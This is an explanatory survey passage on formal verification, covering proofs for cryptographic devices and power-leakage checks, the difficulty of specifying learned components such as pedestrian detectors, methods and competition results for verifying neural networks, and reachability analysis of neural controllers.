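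One of the devices signs certificates. Its specification has 40 lines, its software 2,300, and its Ibex-based hardware 13,500. A signature takes tens of millions of ticks, so comparing only the final results would be too much for a solver. Parfait instead compares the assembly program with the circuit frequently and replaces each pair of matching expressions with a single new symbol, which keeps the formulas small. The check still took 80 hours. Moving the device to another processor, PicoRV32, took a developer two hours and 10 lines of new proof, followed by a 100-hour check.

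Unlike a leakage contract, this result covers only one program on one circuit, so changing either requires another check. It assumes the compilers are correct, and the team connected the machine-checked parts with a pen-and-paper argument. The device produces 1.1 signatures per second, compared with about 13 for two commercial products, though these use different processors. Most of the slowdown comes from the verified C compiler, since the same device produces 8.1 signatures per second with GCC, an ordinary compiler.

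Parfait's attacker can set the device's digital input wires and read its output wires on every tick, but cannot see the wires inside. The model does not include electromagnetic radiation, temperature or power consumption, which can also reveal secrets.

### Power consumption

A chip uses most of its power when wires change value, so its power consumption depends on the data it handles. Cryptographers use masking to keep power measurements from revealing secrets. To mask a secret bit s, a program picks a random bit r and works with two shares, r and s ⊕ r, where ⊕ gives 1 if its inputs differ and 0 otherwise. Each share is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever s is, so measuring one share alone reveals nothing about s.

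Suppose a processor hides a secret bit s by combining it with a random bit r, then writes s ⊕ r into a register that still holds r. The register changes value exactly when s is 1, so its power consumption reveals s. The program's source code doesn't show which values follow one another inside the processor, so a proof has to cover the program and the circuit together. Because r is random, the proof must show that the attacker's measurements have the same probability distribution for every value of s, rather than compare single runs.

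*aLEAKator* (Amiot, Meunier and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that checks this automatically from a processor's circuit description. The tool tracks how the values on the wires depend on secrets and random masks. It also accounts for changes between successive values and for glitches, which are brief false values caused by a gate's inputs arriving at different times. It verified a complete masked implementation of the encryption standard AES on several processors, in 19 to 39 minutes depending on the core.

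The researchers also measured the power consumption of two Arm processors. The programs that aLEAKator had flagged did leak, while the corrected versions showed no leakage. That is good evidence for the model, although a more sensitive measurement could still detect some leakage.

The proof assumes that the attacker can probe only one point in the circuit at a time. An attacker who measures both shares can combine the results to recover s. Protecting against this requires more shares and a proof that covers several probes. The model also omits coupling, in which the signal on one wire affects its neighbours. Coupling depends partly on where the wires lie on the finished chip, which the RTL does not specify.

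## What changes when a component is learned from data?

Designers specify the behaviour of processors, drivers and kernels directly, whereas a learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. For example, an automatic emergency braking system uses a camera to detect pedestrians and brakes if the car is about to hit one. The part that finds pedestrians in the images is usually a neural network, because conventional programs are much worse at this task.

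### What a neural network computes

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an activation function. The most common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose a neuron receives a car's speed v in metres per second and the distance d in metres to an obstacle, and computes:

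max(0, 1.5v − d)

With the obstacle 20 m away, the output is 0 at 10 m/s and 10 at 20 m/s. A braking system could treat any positive output as a command to brake. A full network feeds each layer's outputs into the next, and a network that processes images may have millions of weights.

Training sets these weights, which start out random. A training program runs the network on examples for which people have supplied the right answers, measures the error, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many repetitions the error is usually small, but nobody chose the individual weights or can explain why they have the values they do. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, point out that training depends heavily on chance. Retraining on the same data can give different weights, and a proof about the original network doesn't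 apply to the retrained one.

Once training ends, the network is normally a fixed function made of simple arithmetic. A proof like the one for *wc* could show that a chip computes this function correctly, but not that the function recognises pedestrians.

### A specification for every component

The requirement for the whole car is easy to write down. For every moment t and every pedestrian i:

speed(t) > 0 implies distanceᵢ(t) > 0

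The corresponding requirement for the network is that it reports a pedestrian whenever an image shows one. To state this mathematically, we would need a formula over pixels that is true of exactly the images that show a pedestrian, and nobody has such a formula.

The main obstacle to verifying a pedestrian detector is that no formula distinguishes a pedestrian from a statue or a reflection in a shop window. HIVE could verify an adder for every pair of inputs because a solver can compare the circuit with the formula a + b. A detector that programmers wrote by hand would also have no such formula to be compared with. The number of possible images is a lesser obstacle, although it is very large. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers from 0 to 255, so the number of possible images has more than four million digits.

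According to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. This specification is always incomplete, so developers have to assume that the network behaves sensibly between the examples. The examples can also contain errors, such as a pedestrian nobody labeled, or accidental patterns. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. A pedestrian detector that relied on zebra crossings could likewise do well on its examples and fail on other parts of the road.

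### A model of the surroundings

Proofs usually assume that a system's surroundings can do anything within stated limits, such as the Pancake driver's device contracts. Such limits are much harder to choose for a street. A car that travels at 10 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 m to stop. If the model allows a pedestrian to step out 5 m ahead, a checker will report a collision that no software could prevent. Excluding this case means the proof doesn't apply to streets where people step out from between parked cars.

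The model also has to describe what the camera records in rain, glare or darkness, and it can't list everything the car might meet. The National Academies use the term "open world" for a setting where new kinds of object keep appearing. Even a small change can matter. The Academies describe a drone controller, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second but lost easily to human champions after a slight change to the track.

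Engineers can restrict a system to the conditions they designed it for, such as motorways in daylight and good weather for a self-driving car. But the system then has to recognise when it has left those conditions. If the car uses another learned component to detect fog, that component will make mistakes too.

### An internal structure that divides the proof

The CHERIoT-Ibex team proved their data invariant one block at a time, and software engineers similarly use contracts to verify one function at a time. This works because designers give each block or function a job that they can describe. Training a neural network doesn't produce such descriptions for its parts. Engineers could split a network between its third and fourth layers, but they would have no contract for the numbers passing between them.

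The lack of a specification also makes it harder to divide the proof about the car into parts. Engineers may be able to prove that the braking controller stops the car in time if the detector reports every pedestrian within a certain distance. Normally they would then prove that the detector does this, but they can't state that property in terms of the detector's input.

### Five challenges and fifteen principles

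Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry analysed these problems in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, which first appeared in 2016 and which they later updated. Their main example is also emergency braking. They start from the three inputs that formal verification needs, which are a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. Learned components make all three hard to write. The researchers add two further challenges, concerning the tools that search for proofs and the way engineers design systems, and propose three principles for each of the five:

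| Challenge | Proposed principles |
|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Combine probabilities with worst-case assumptions; derive the necessary assumptions from the system itself; learn models of human behaviour from data and keep updating them |
| Writing the specification | Start with the whole system; combine yes-or-no requirements with numerical scores; infer specifications from data |
| Modelling the learned component | Generate simpler models automatically; use explanations of the component's outputs; analyse meaningful features of a scene instead of pixels |
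| Building verification tools | Generate random data under formal constraints; measure how well or how probably a system meets its requirements; infer contracts for components |
| Designing the system | Build components to satisfy a specification; let learning adjust a controller only within safe limits; combine proofs at design time with monitoring during operation |

A tool could derive assumptions about pedestrians from the system, instead of starting with the usual guess about what they do. It would look for the weakest assumption under which the car is safe, such as "nobody appears within 6.25 m of a car travelling at 10 m/s". The car's sensors could then check for violations. Seshia and his colleagues report that this has worked in simple cases but needs more research to become practical.

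Using meaningful features partly avoids the problem of defining a pedestrian. An engineer describes a scene by a few quantities, such as the pedestrian's position, the colour of their coat and the time of day, and a program called a renderer produces the image. The engineer knows the right answer because they put the pedestrian there. But the results cover only scenes the renderer can draw, and they apply to a real car only if the images are close enough to what its camera would record.

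### Starting with the car or with the component

Following the advice to start with the whole system can greatly reduce what the detector has to do. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s, takes 0.4 seconds to react and then brakes at 7.5 m/s². It covers 6 m before braking and 15 m while braking, so it has to detect a stationary pedestrian in its path from more than 21 m away. If the pedestrian becomes visible at 36 m and the camera takes ten images a second, the car moves 1.5 m between images. The camera therefore takes ten images before it is too late to stop, and the network needs to find the pedestrian in only one of them.

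This is a much weaker demand than finding every pedestrian in every image. The requirements for the whole car would also have to limit false alarms, since a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind.

The weaker requirement is still difficult to verify. Images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a dark coat that causes an error in the first may well cause one in all the others. If errors were independent, a network that missed pedestrians in 1% of images would miss the pedestrian in all ten with a probability of only 1 in 10²⁰. The requirement also still contains the word "pedestrian". By starting with the car, engineers can work out which errors matter, but they still need a way to prove that the network avoids them.

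The National Academies argue for specifying the component directly, in terms of data and accuracy. Engineers divide the intended conditions into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing. For each scenario, they decide how much training data the network needs and how that data should vary. They plot accuracy against the amount of data to set a realistic target. A separate team collects its own test data. The network must also estimate its uncertainty correctly, so that predictions it assigns a probability of 99% are right 99% of the time.

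Developers can do all this for networks that are far too large for current proof methods, and they can test a detector before the rest of the car exists. Setting a target for each scenario also prevents good results in common situations from hiding poor ones in rare situations. But the evidence is statistical, and it depends on the test data resembling what the car will encounter. The National Academies acknowledge that nobody can check this resemblance before deployment for new kinds of object.

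Engineers need both approaches, because the right accuracy target depends on how well the rest of the car copes with errors. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues criticise researchers for verifying models instead of systems, and argue that a system is safe only if all its components and their interactions are safe. Their criticism is fair, but requiring every component to be safe is too strict if any error makes a component unsafe. The braking system can work with a detector that misses a pedestrian in nine images but finds them in the tenth.

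### Four roles for a learned component

What engineers can specify depends on the network's role.

A network that **approximates a known function** can have a complete specification. For example, a car might use a small network to estimate its stopping distance, v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its braking deceleration. The specification could require an error of at most half a metre at every speed up to 40 m/s. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a review of 46 studies by Newcomb and Ochoa, describes a method that uses a network as the reference for a compressed copy, which stores its numbers less precisely. The method checks that their outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount within a given range of inputs. It doesn't check that the original network is correct, so if the original overlooks a pedestrian, the copy may do so too.

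A network that controls a machine receives quantities such as speed and distance, so engineers can use physics to specify which actions are safe, even if they don't know which is best. One study in the review examined a network that prevents aircraft collisions by changing the aircraft's vertical speed. It divided the dangerous situations into small regions, calculated a range of safe accelerations for each, and used a solver to check whether the network's commands always stayed within that range. This separated the regions that could be proved safe from those that might be unsafe. Engineers can also prove partial properties such as monotonicity, for example that a shorter distance never leads to weaker braking. Another study checked monotonicity for a network in an avionics system.

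Engineers can usually specify how a perception network should behave only near particular examples. They take an image that a person has labelled and require the network to give the same answer for every image that differs from it by less than a set amount. This property is called local robustness. DeepCert, one of the tools in the review, can check whether a given kind of change to an image, up to a chosen strength, could cause a wrong answer. The result covers only variations of that image, so it doesn't guarantee that a car will recognise the next pedestrian it meets. If the network is wrong about the original image, robustness means it is wrong about the similar ones too.

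A **language model that plans** is the hardest learned component to specify. Suppose a passenger asks a car to "stop near the school, but somewhere quiet", and a language model turns this into a route. Engineers can require the route to obey traffic rules and check it with an ordinary program, but they have no formula for what the passenger meant. The only study of chatbots in the review checked whether conversations followed a prescribed sequence of steps. Even this required software that converts each user's request into structured data, which not every chatbot has.

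### What current work covers

Newcomb and Ochoa selected their 46 studies from 916 search results published between 2020 and June 2025. Grouping their categories by subject gives the following totals:

| Subject | Studies |
|---|---|
| Neural controllers | 11 |
| Systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) | 8 |
| Perception, including networks that label every pixel | 7 |
| Recurrent networks, which process sequences | 4 |
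| Networks that store numbers with reduced precision | 4 |
| Chatbots | 1 |
| Other | 11 |

These totals are rough because some categories describe a network's purpose and others its design. The properties in this field mostly concern robustness, safety limits on outputs, and fairness, which requires that predictions not depend on a sensitive characteristic such as ethnicity. Dolcetti and colleagues describe robustness as one of the most common properties.

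Most of the networks in the review were small or medium-sized, and many studies used narrow benchmarks without trying the method in real conditions. All but about two studies applied formal methods only after training, so the results did not help produce a better network. Only seven studies explicitly discussed their limitations. The review covered four digital libraries, excluded preprints, and required search terms related to testing and safety-critical systems, so it may have missed relevant work, including work on language models.

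The National Academies reached a similar conclusion about perception in 2025. They described verification methods as "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models, because researchers had tested the methods mainly on small images. They also noted that engineers often can't describe a change in the weather as a simple change to pixels. For foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks, they judged that existing methods could not scale enough to give meaningful safety guarantees.

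Dolcetti and colleagues report that the networks in the field's main verification competition have between a few hundred and a few million parameters, which are the numbers set during training. Large language models can have hundreds of billions. But even emergency braking can require networks larger than those in the competition. Some of the networks that Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry used in their braking example had up to 60 million parameters.

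## How is a property of a single neural network proved?

Engineers can state narrow properties of a network exactly, even though nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Proving most of these properties means showing that, for a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. An input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample.

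For local robustness, if the labelled image has pixel values a₁, a₂ and so on, X allows each value xᵢ to differ from aᵢ by at most a small number ε. For example, ε = 2/255 lets each value change by up to two levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Y requires that the correct label still receive the highest score.

The best-known examples of another kind of property concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid a collision. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes its 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Five inputs describe the two aircraft, including their speeds and the distance between them. Each of the five outputs is the score for one possible piece of advice, such as a strong left turn, and the system issues the advice with the lowest score. One property requires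 that the advice "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Of the ten properties, four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 problems.

### Two neurons by hand

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons whose outputs are added:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The property to prove is that y is at most 1. Trying inputs one by one can never finish, because there are infinitely many.

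The simplest method replaces each number with an interval. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x, and each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property. The first neuron reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1, but the method does not track that both neurons depend on the same x.

One remedy is to split the input range at 0. If x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which completes the proof.

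Another remedy keeps x in the bounds. On the range from −1 to 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line that joins its two endpoints, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. Similarly, ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x cancels, and the proof needs no split.

### Bound propagation

Tools apply the same idea to whole networks. If a neuron's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l). If z cannot change sign, the neuron either always outputs 0 or always outputs z, so no approximation is necessary. The tool writes a bound on the network's output in terms of the last layer, then works backward, replacing each neuron's output with its linear bound, until the expression depends only on the network's inputs. It can then compute the bound's worst case over X directly.

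The lower bound can use any slope α from 0 to 1, because ReLU(z) is at least αz for all of them. In the example, slope 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second give only y ≥ x, and x can be as low as −1. Equal slopes make the x cancel again and give y ≥ 0. In a large network the best slopes are not obvious, so tools such as α,β-CROWN improve them in small repeated steps, much as training improves weights. The calculations suit graphics processors (GPUs), which can compute many bounds at the same time.

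Other tools pass a geometric shape through the network, layer by layer. One such shape, the zonotope, records how several values depend on shared quantities, so it keeps some of the information that intervals lose.

### Branch and bound

Linear bounds can also be too weak. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) for x between −1 and 1, and the property is that the result never exceeds 0. The property holds, since the result is −x for positive x and 0 otherwise. But the best upper line for the first neuron is (x + 1)/2, which is ½ at x = 0, and every lower line for the second neuron is 0 there. The upper bound on the result at x = 0 is therefore ½, whatever slope the tool chooses for the lower line. If the tool splits the range at 0, each neuron is linear on each half, so the bounds are exact and prove the property.

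Branch and bound automates these splits. The tool computes a bound for all of X and stops if that proves the property. Otherwise it divides the problem in two and repeats this on each part with tighter bounds, discarding every part for which it proves the property. Meanwhile it looks for counterexamples, usually by moving an input step by step in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation.

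Splitting the input ranges is practical when a network has few inputs, as in ACAS Xu. An image network has thousands of inputs, and halving each range once would produce too many parts to check. For image networks, tools usually split on a neuron instead, with one case where the neuron's input is positive and one where it is negative.

The 2026 competition included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and propagates linear bounds but never splits. It proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold, while five tools that split proved all 139.

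### Reluplex and other solvers

A third approach treats the network as a set of constraints and uses a solver to search for a counterexample. *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, presented such a solver and tested it on ACAS Xu. The solver could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could.

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. A ReLU is not linear, so the solver temporarily allows a mismatch between a neuron's input and output and repairs it later, as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains. In the two-neuron example, it would look for a solution with y above 1. It might start with x = 0.5 and outputs of 0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 1.1. The second output is wrong, because ReLU(−0.5) is 0. If the solver corrects it, the first output has to rise to 1.1, and so does x, which puts x outside its range.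 When repairs keep failing, the solver splits the neuron into its two cases. In each case only linear constraints remain, and they have no solution, so the property holds. Reluplex often avoids splitting most of the neurons, which made it fast enough to be useful.

Mixed-integer programming instead gives each neuron a switch δ that must be 0 or 1. For an input x between −1 and 1, the output a of a ReLU satisfies

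a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ δ, a ≤ x + 1 − δ

With δ = 1 these constraints force a = x, and with δ = 0 they force a = 0. If the solver temporarily lets δ be a fraction, the largest possible a is (x + 1)/2, which is the line from the hand proof. Current tools combine these methods. α,β-CROWN uses integer programming on smaller networks. Another tool, NeuralSAT, borrows a technique from SAT solvers. It records combinations of neuron states that lead to a contradiction so that it never tries them again.

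### Why some problems stay hard

*Reluplex* also contains a proof that the problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The proof turns a Boolean formula into a network. For the clause "p or q or not r", the network has a neuron ReLU(r − p − q). When the inputs are 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The inputs can also be fractions between 0 and 1, so a second group of neurons is used to compute p − ReLU(2p − 1) for each input p, which is 0 only if p is exactly 0 or 1. The property to check is that no input makes all of these values 0. A counterexample would make every clause true using only 0s and 1s, so it would be a solution of the formula. A fast method for checking all networks would therefore also be a fast method for solving all formulas.

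In the worst case, a tool has to consider both states of every neuron, which means 2³⁰⁰ combinations for the 300 neurons of ACAS Xu. Most problems are far easier because bounds often determine the states of many neurons at once. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all.

A method is *sound* if every property it claims to prove really holds. It is *complete* if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, because they may neither prove nor disprove the property, as in the two-neuron example. Branch and bound on a ReLU network can be both sound and complete, because only linear constraints remain once every neuron's state is fixed. In practice, a complete method can still run out of time. SobolBox, which estimates the range of outputs from samples, is unsound when it reports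 that a property holds, because a violation may lie between the samples.

### What the competitions measured

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and an incorrect result loses 150. On each benchmark, a set of related problems, the best tool scores 100 and the others score a proportion of that.

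α,β-CROWN won both of the latest competitions. In 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it scored 1,567 out of 1,600 in the main track, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430 and PyRAT with 1,228. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in the main track. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279 and PyRAT with 1,814.

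The winner solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in 2026, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the problems came from a single benchmark with very small networks, so the average hides large differences:

| Benchmark (2026) | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
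| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | up to 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 images | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

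*Results of α,β-CROWN, from Ladner and colleagues.*

Verification methods have improved considerably since the original ACAS Xu checks, which took between seconds and days and sometimes never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within the limit of about two minutes, often in a few seconds. The 47 violations show that the networks break some of their properties, but whether such an error could lead to a collision depends on how the aircraft then move.

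The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, the largest network, though some of these properties allowed only one pixel to change. It failed on more than a third of the problems for the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The benchmark's designers had also removed the images that a simple method could verify, as they did for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, so these figures are not success rates on ordinary images.

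Six image networks that their developers had trained to be robust and easy to verify give a better indication. α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. One network labelled 83.5% of its images correctly, and the tool could prove local robustness with ε = 2/255 for 66.0%. Another, trained for ε = 8/255, labelled only 57.2% correctly, with a proof for 35.5%. Across all six networks, 5% of the attempts ran out of time. Training for larger changes evidently lowers accuracy a lot, and many correct answers still have no proof.

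### When tools disagree

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that a property holds is harder to check. The hardware model checker rIC3 supplies a proof that a separate program can verify, but these tools do not have to. The organisers can therefore penalise a false claim only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

In 2026 the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 vision transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. But it gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks and solved only 6 of 180 problems on simpler image networks. The transformer benchmark's designers had filtered out nearly all images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT's transformer results may be correct, but the competition provides little evidence that they are.

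In a similar case from 2025, a tool called NNV claimed to have proved 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties, while α,β-CROWN produced counterexamples to 29. At least 19 properties must therefore have both a claimed proof and a counterexample. NNV has a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so not all of its claims are proofs. NNV still won this benchmark without a penalty under the organisers' strict scoring.

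Rounding can make the same network give slightly different outputs on different machines. Kaulen and colleagues therefore also published a second scoring, which accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by at most a millionth. Under this scoring, NNV had 19 incorrect results, and SobolBox's total rose from 55 to 437.

Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition had at least one incorrect result. Agate had 955 and NeuralSAT had 94. Many of Agate's were due to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

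Such proofs would be particularly useful for Vibecheck, which two developers created in two months with Claude Code. It came second with no incorrect results, but no independent program confirms the properties it reports as proved. The proofs that agents wrote for xv6, by contrast, were checked by Rocq.

### How far this is from deployed networks

VGG-16 has far more parameters than the few million that Dolcetti and colleagues gave as the competition's upper limit, and it is larger even than the networks in Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's braking example. The largest language models are more than a thousand times larger than VGG-16.

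The sentence classification benchmark leaves that gap open because the tools verify only the small network that classifies a language model's output. One task is to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the small network, which has 128 hidden neurons, classifies the list. X is the smallest box that contains the numbers for a sentence and a set of rephrasings, so a proof covers other rephrasings only if their numbers also fall inside the box.

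The properties have become more varied. Besides robustness and the ACAS Xu rules, the 2026 benchmarks included limits on the error of networks that look up database entries and on how far a network's plan for a power grid may violate physical constraints. A new specification format can also express properties that compare several runs of a network, or two different networks. One benchmark contained 50 monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu written in this format, and the tools found a counterexample to every one.

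### Inputs outside the set

These proofs apply only to the inputs in X. The ACAS Xu properties cover only some possible encounters and do not restrict the network's advice in the others. A few benchmarks cover every state a system can be in, but they involve small control tasks, with networks that have two to six inputs and at most a few thousand parameters.

For images, the sets contain a huge number of images, all very close to the original. A 32 by 32 pixel image has 3,072 colour values. With ε = 2/255, each value can take five levels, so one proof covers about 10²¹⁴⁷ images, far more than anyone could test. But if the same scene is slightly brighter and every value rises by three levels, the new image is outside the set and the proof doesn't apply to it.

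## How is a neural controller proved safe together with the machine it steers?

Each ACAS Xu property concerns one piece of advice at a time. But the advice changes how the aircraft flies, so the networks' next input, a second later, depends on their earlier advice. To prove that two aircraft never collide, we have to analyse the networks together with the aircraft's motion.

Let x(t) be the state of a machine at step t, N the network that controls it, and f a function that describes its physics. Then

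x(t+1) = f(x(t), N(x(t)))

For a braking car, x(t) could be the speed and the distance to an obstacle, and N(x(t)) would be the braking force. Engineers call this a closed loop because the controller and the machine act on each other. To establish safety, the proof must show that the system cannot reach an unsafe state from any permitted initial state. Some specifications also require the system to reach a goal by a deadline.

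This is the same kind of claim as for a circuit, but the state consists of real numbers, so a model checker cannot go through all the states or store them bit by bit.

### Computing the reachable set

Computing the exact set of reachable states is rarely feasible, so tools compute a larger set that certainly contains it. The simplest method uses boxes, which give a range for each state variable:

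1. Start with a box that contains every initial state.
2. Bound the network's output over this box, for example by bound propagation.
3. Use the physics to compute a new box that contains every possible next state.
4. If the new box contains no unsafe state, go back to step 2 with the new box.

If the boxes avoid all unsafe states up to step T, the system is safe for T steps. An overlap is inconclusive, because the system may never enter the unsafe part of the box.

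Real machines also move between control steps. A typical controller reads the state every tenth of a second and holds its output constant until the next reading. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) handles this by bounding the network's output at each reading, then computing a set that contains every state the machine can pass through before the next one. It describes these sets with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an added error interval.

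### Why the estimates grow

Suppose the state is a single number x between −1 and 1, the network computes N(x) = −0.5x, and the physics adds the network's output to the state:

x' = x + N(x)

When x lies between −1 and 1, the next state, x + N(x), equals 0.5x and so lies between −0.5 and 0.5. But a tool that bounds the network separately computes only that N(x) lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding this to the range of x gives −1.5 to 1.5. This range is too wide because it allows N(x) to be 0.5 when x is 1, although N(1) is −0.5.

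The tool treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same x. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) calls this the dependency problem. The same loss of information made the interval bound too weak for the two-neuron network, but in a closed loop it recurs at every step. The controller steadily brings the system to rest, and after ten steps the true range is about −0.001 to 0.001. The computed range is about −58 to 58, which suggests that the system might be out of control.

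One remedy is to split the range of x into smaller pieces. If x lies between 0.9 and 1, N(x) lies between −0.5 and −0.45, and the sum lies between 0.4 and 0.55. Combining the results from twenty pieces of this width gives a range of −0.55 to 0.55, which is close to the true one. With four state variables, however, splitting each one into twenty produces 160,000 pieces, and with twelve it produces about 4 × 10¹⁵.

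A better remedy is to express the network's bounds in terms of x, as linear bound propagation does, and add the physics before computing the range. Here x − 0.5x becomes 0.5x, and the range is exact. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) generalizes this idea by combining the effects of the physics and the network before bounding the result. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) similarly treats the network and the physics as one computation and bounds its output.

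Boxes also lose precision when a system has several variables. Suppose the state is a point in a square, and each step rotates it by 45 degrees around the square's centre. The rotated square stands on one corner, so an upright box around it must be √2 times as wide as the original square. The next step rotates this whole box, including the corners that no real state occupies. After eight steps the true set is the original square again, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

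### One step at a time or several together

The boxes in this example grow because each step starts from the previous box, and a box doesn't capture how its variables are related. A tool can avoid this growth by describing several steps in a single problem. If it writes the state after eight steps directly in terms of the initial state, the rotations add up to a full turn and the bound is exact.

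*Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls the step-by-step approach *concrete* reachability and the combined approach *symbolic* reachability. Its tool, OvertPoly, can do either using integer programming. The combined problem contains a copy of the network and the physics for each step, much as bounded model checking copies a circuit for each clock tick, so it becomes slow to solve as the number of steps grows. As a compromise, a tool can combine only a few steps at a time. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that including more steps in each problem gives tighter bounds because the tool adds fewer overestimates.

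*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combined multi-step analysis with the branch-and-bound methods that work well for single networks. Its tool, CLIPPER, first makes a quick step-by-step pass to find a rough range for every variable. It then bounds each nonlinear part of the physics from above and below with linear functions that hold over these ranges. CLIPPER can then treat the physics as additional network layers and propagate linear bounds from a late step back to the initial state.

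If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem by dividing either a neuron into its two cases or the range of a state variable at any step. It first tries the split it estimates will tighten the bounds most. In two tests, allowing splits at later steps made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial states the same number of times.

CLIPPER was faster than OvertPoly, taking 79 seconds instead of 66 minutes on a model of a car steering towards a goal. OvertPoly also requires ReLU neurons, whereas CLIPPER accepts other activation functions.

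### What the tools can prove

Akinwande and colleagues took their test problems from ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of verification tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest results for neural controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The competition analyses most of them in continuous time, while CLIPPER analyses versions that advance in discrete steps. The two sets of times also come from different computers, so they give only a rough comparison:

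| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CLIPPER, discrete time | CORA, continuous time | CROWN-Reach, continuous time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s |
| Cart on a spring, stays within limits | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 9.0 s | 2.9 s |
| Cart on a spring, reaches a goal | 4 | 10 | Violated | 4.7 s | 7.1 s |
| Car steering to a goal | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s |
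| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | Violated | 4.1 s | 0.6 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | 5.2 s | 3.2 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Inconclusive | 33 s | 58 min |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | No result |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 412 s | 135 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 30 | 106 s | 2.3 s | 22 s |

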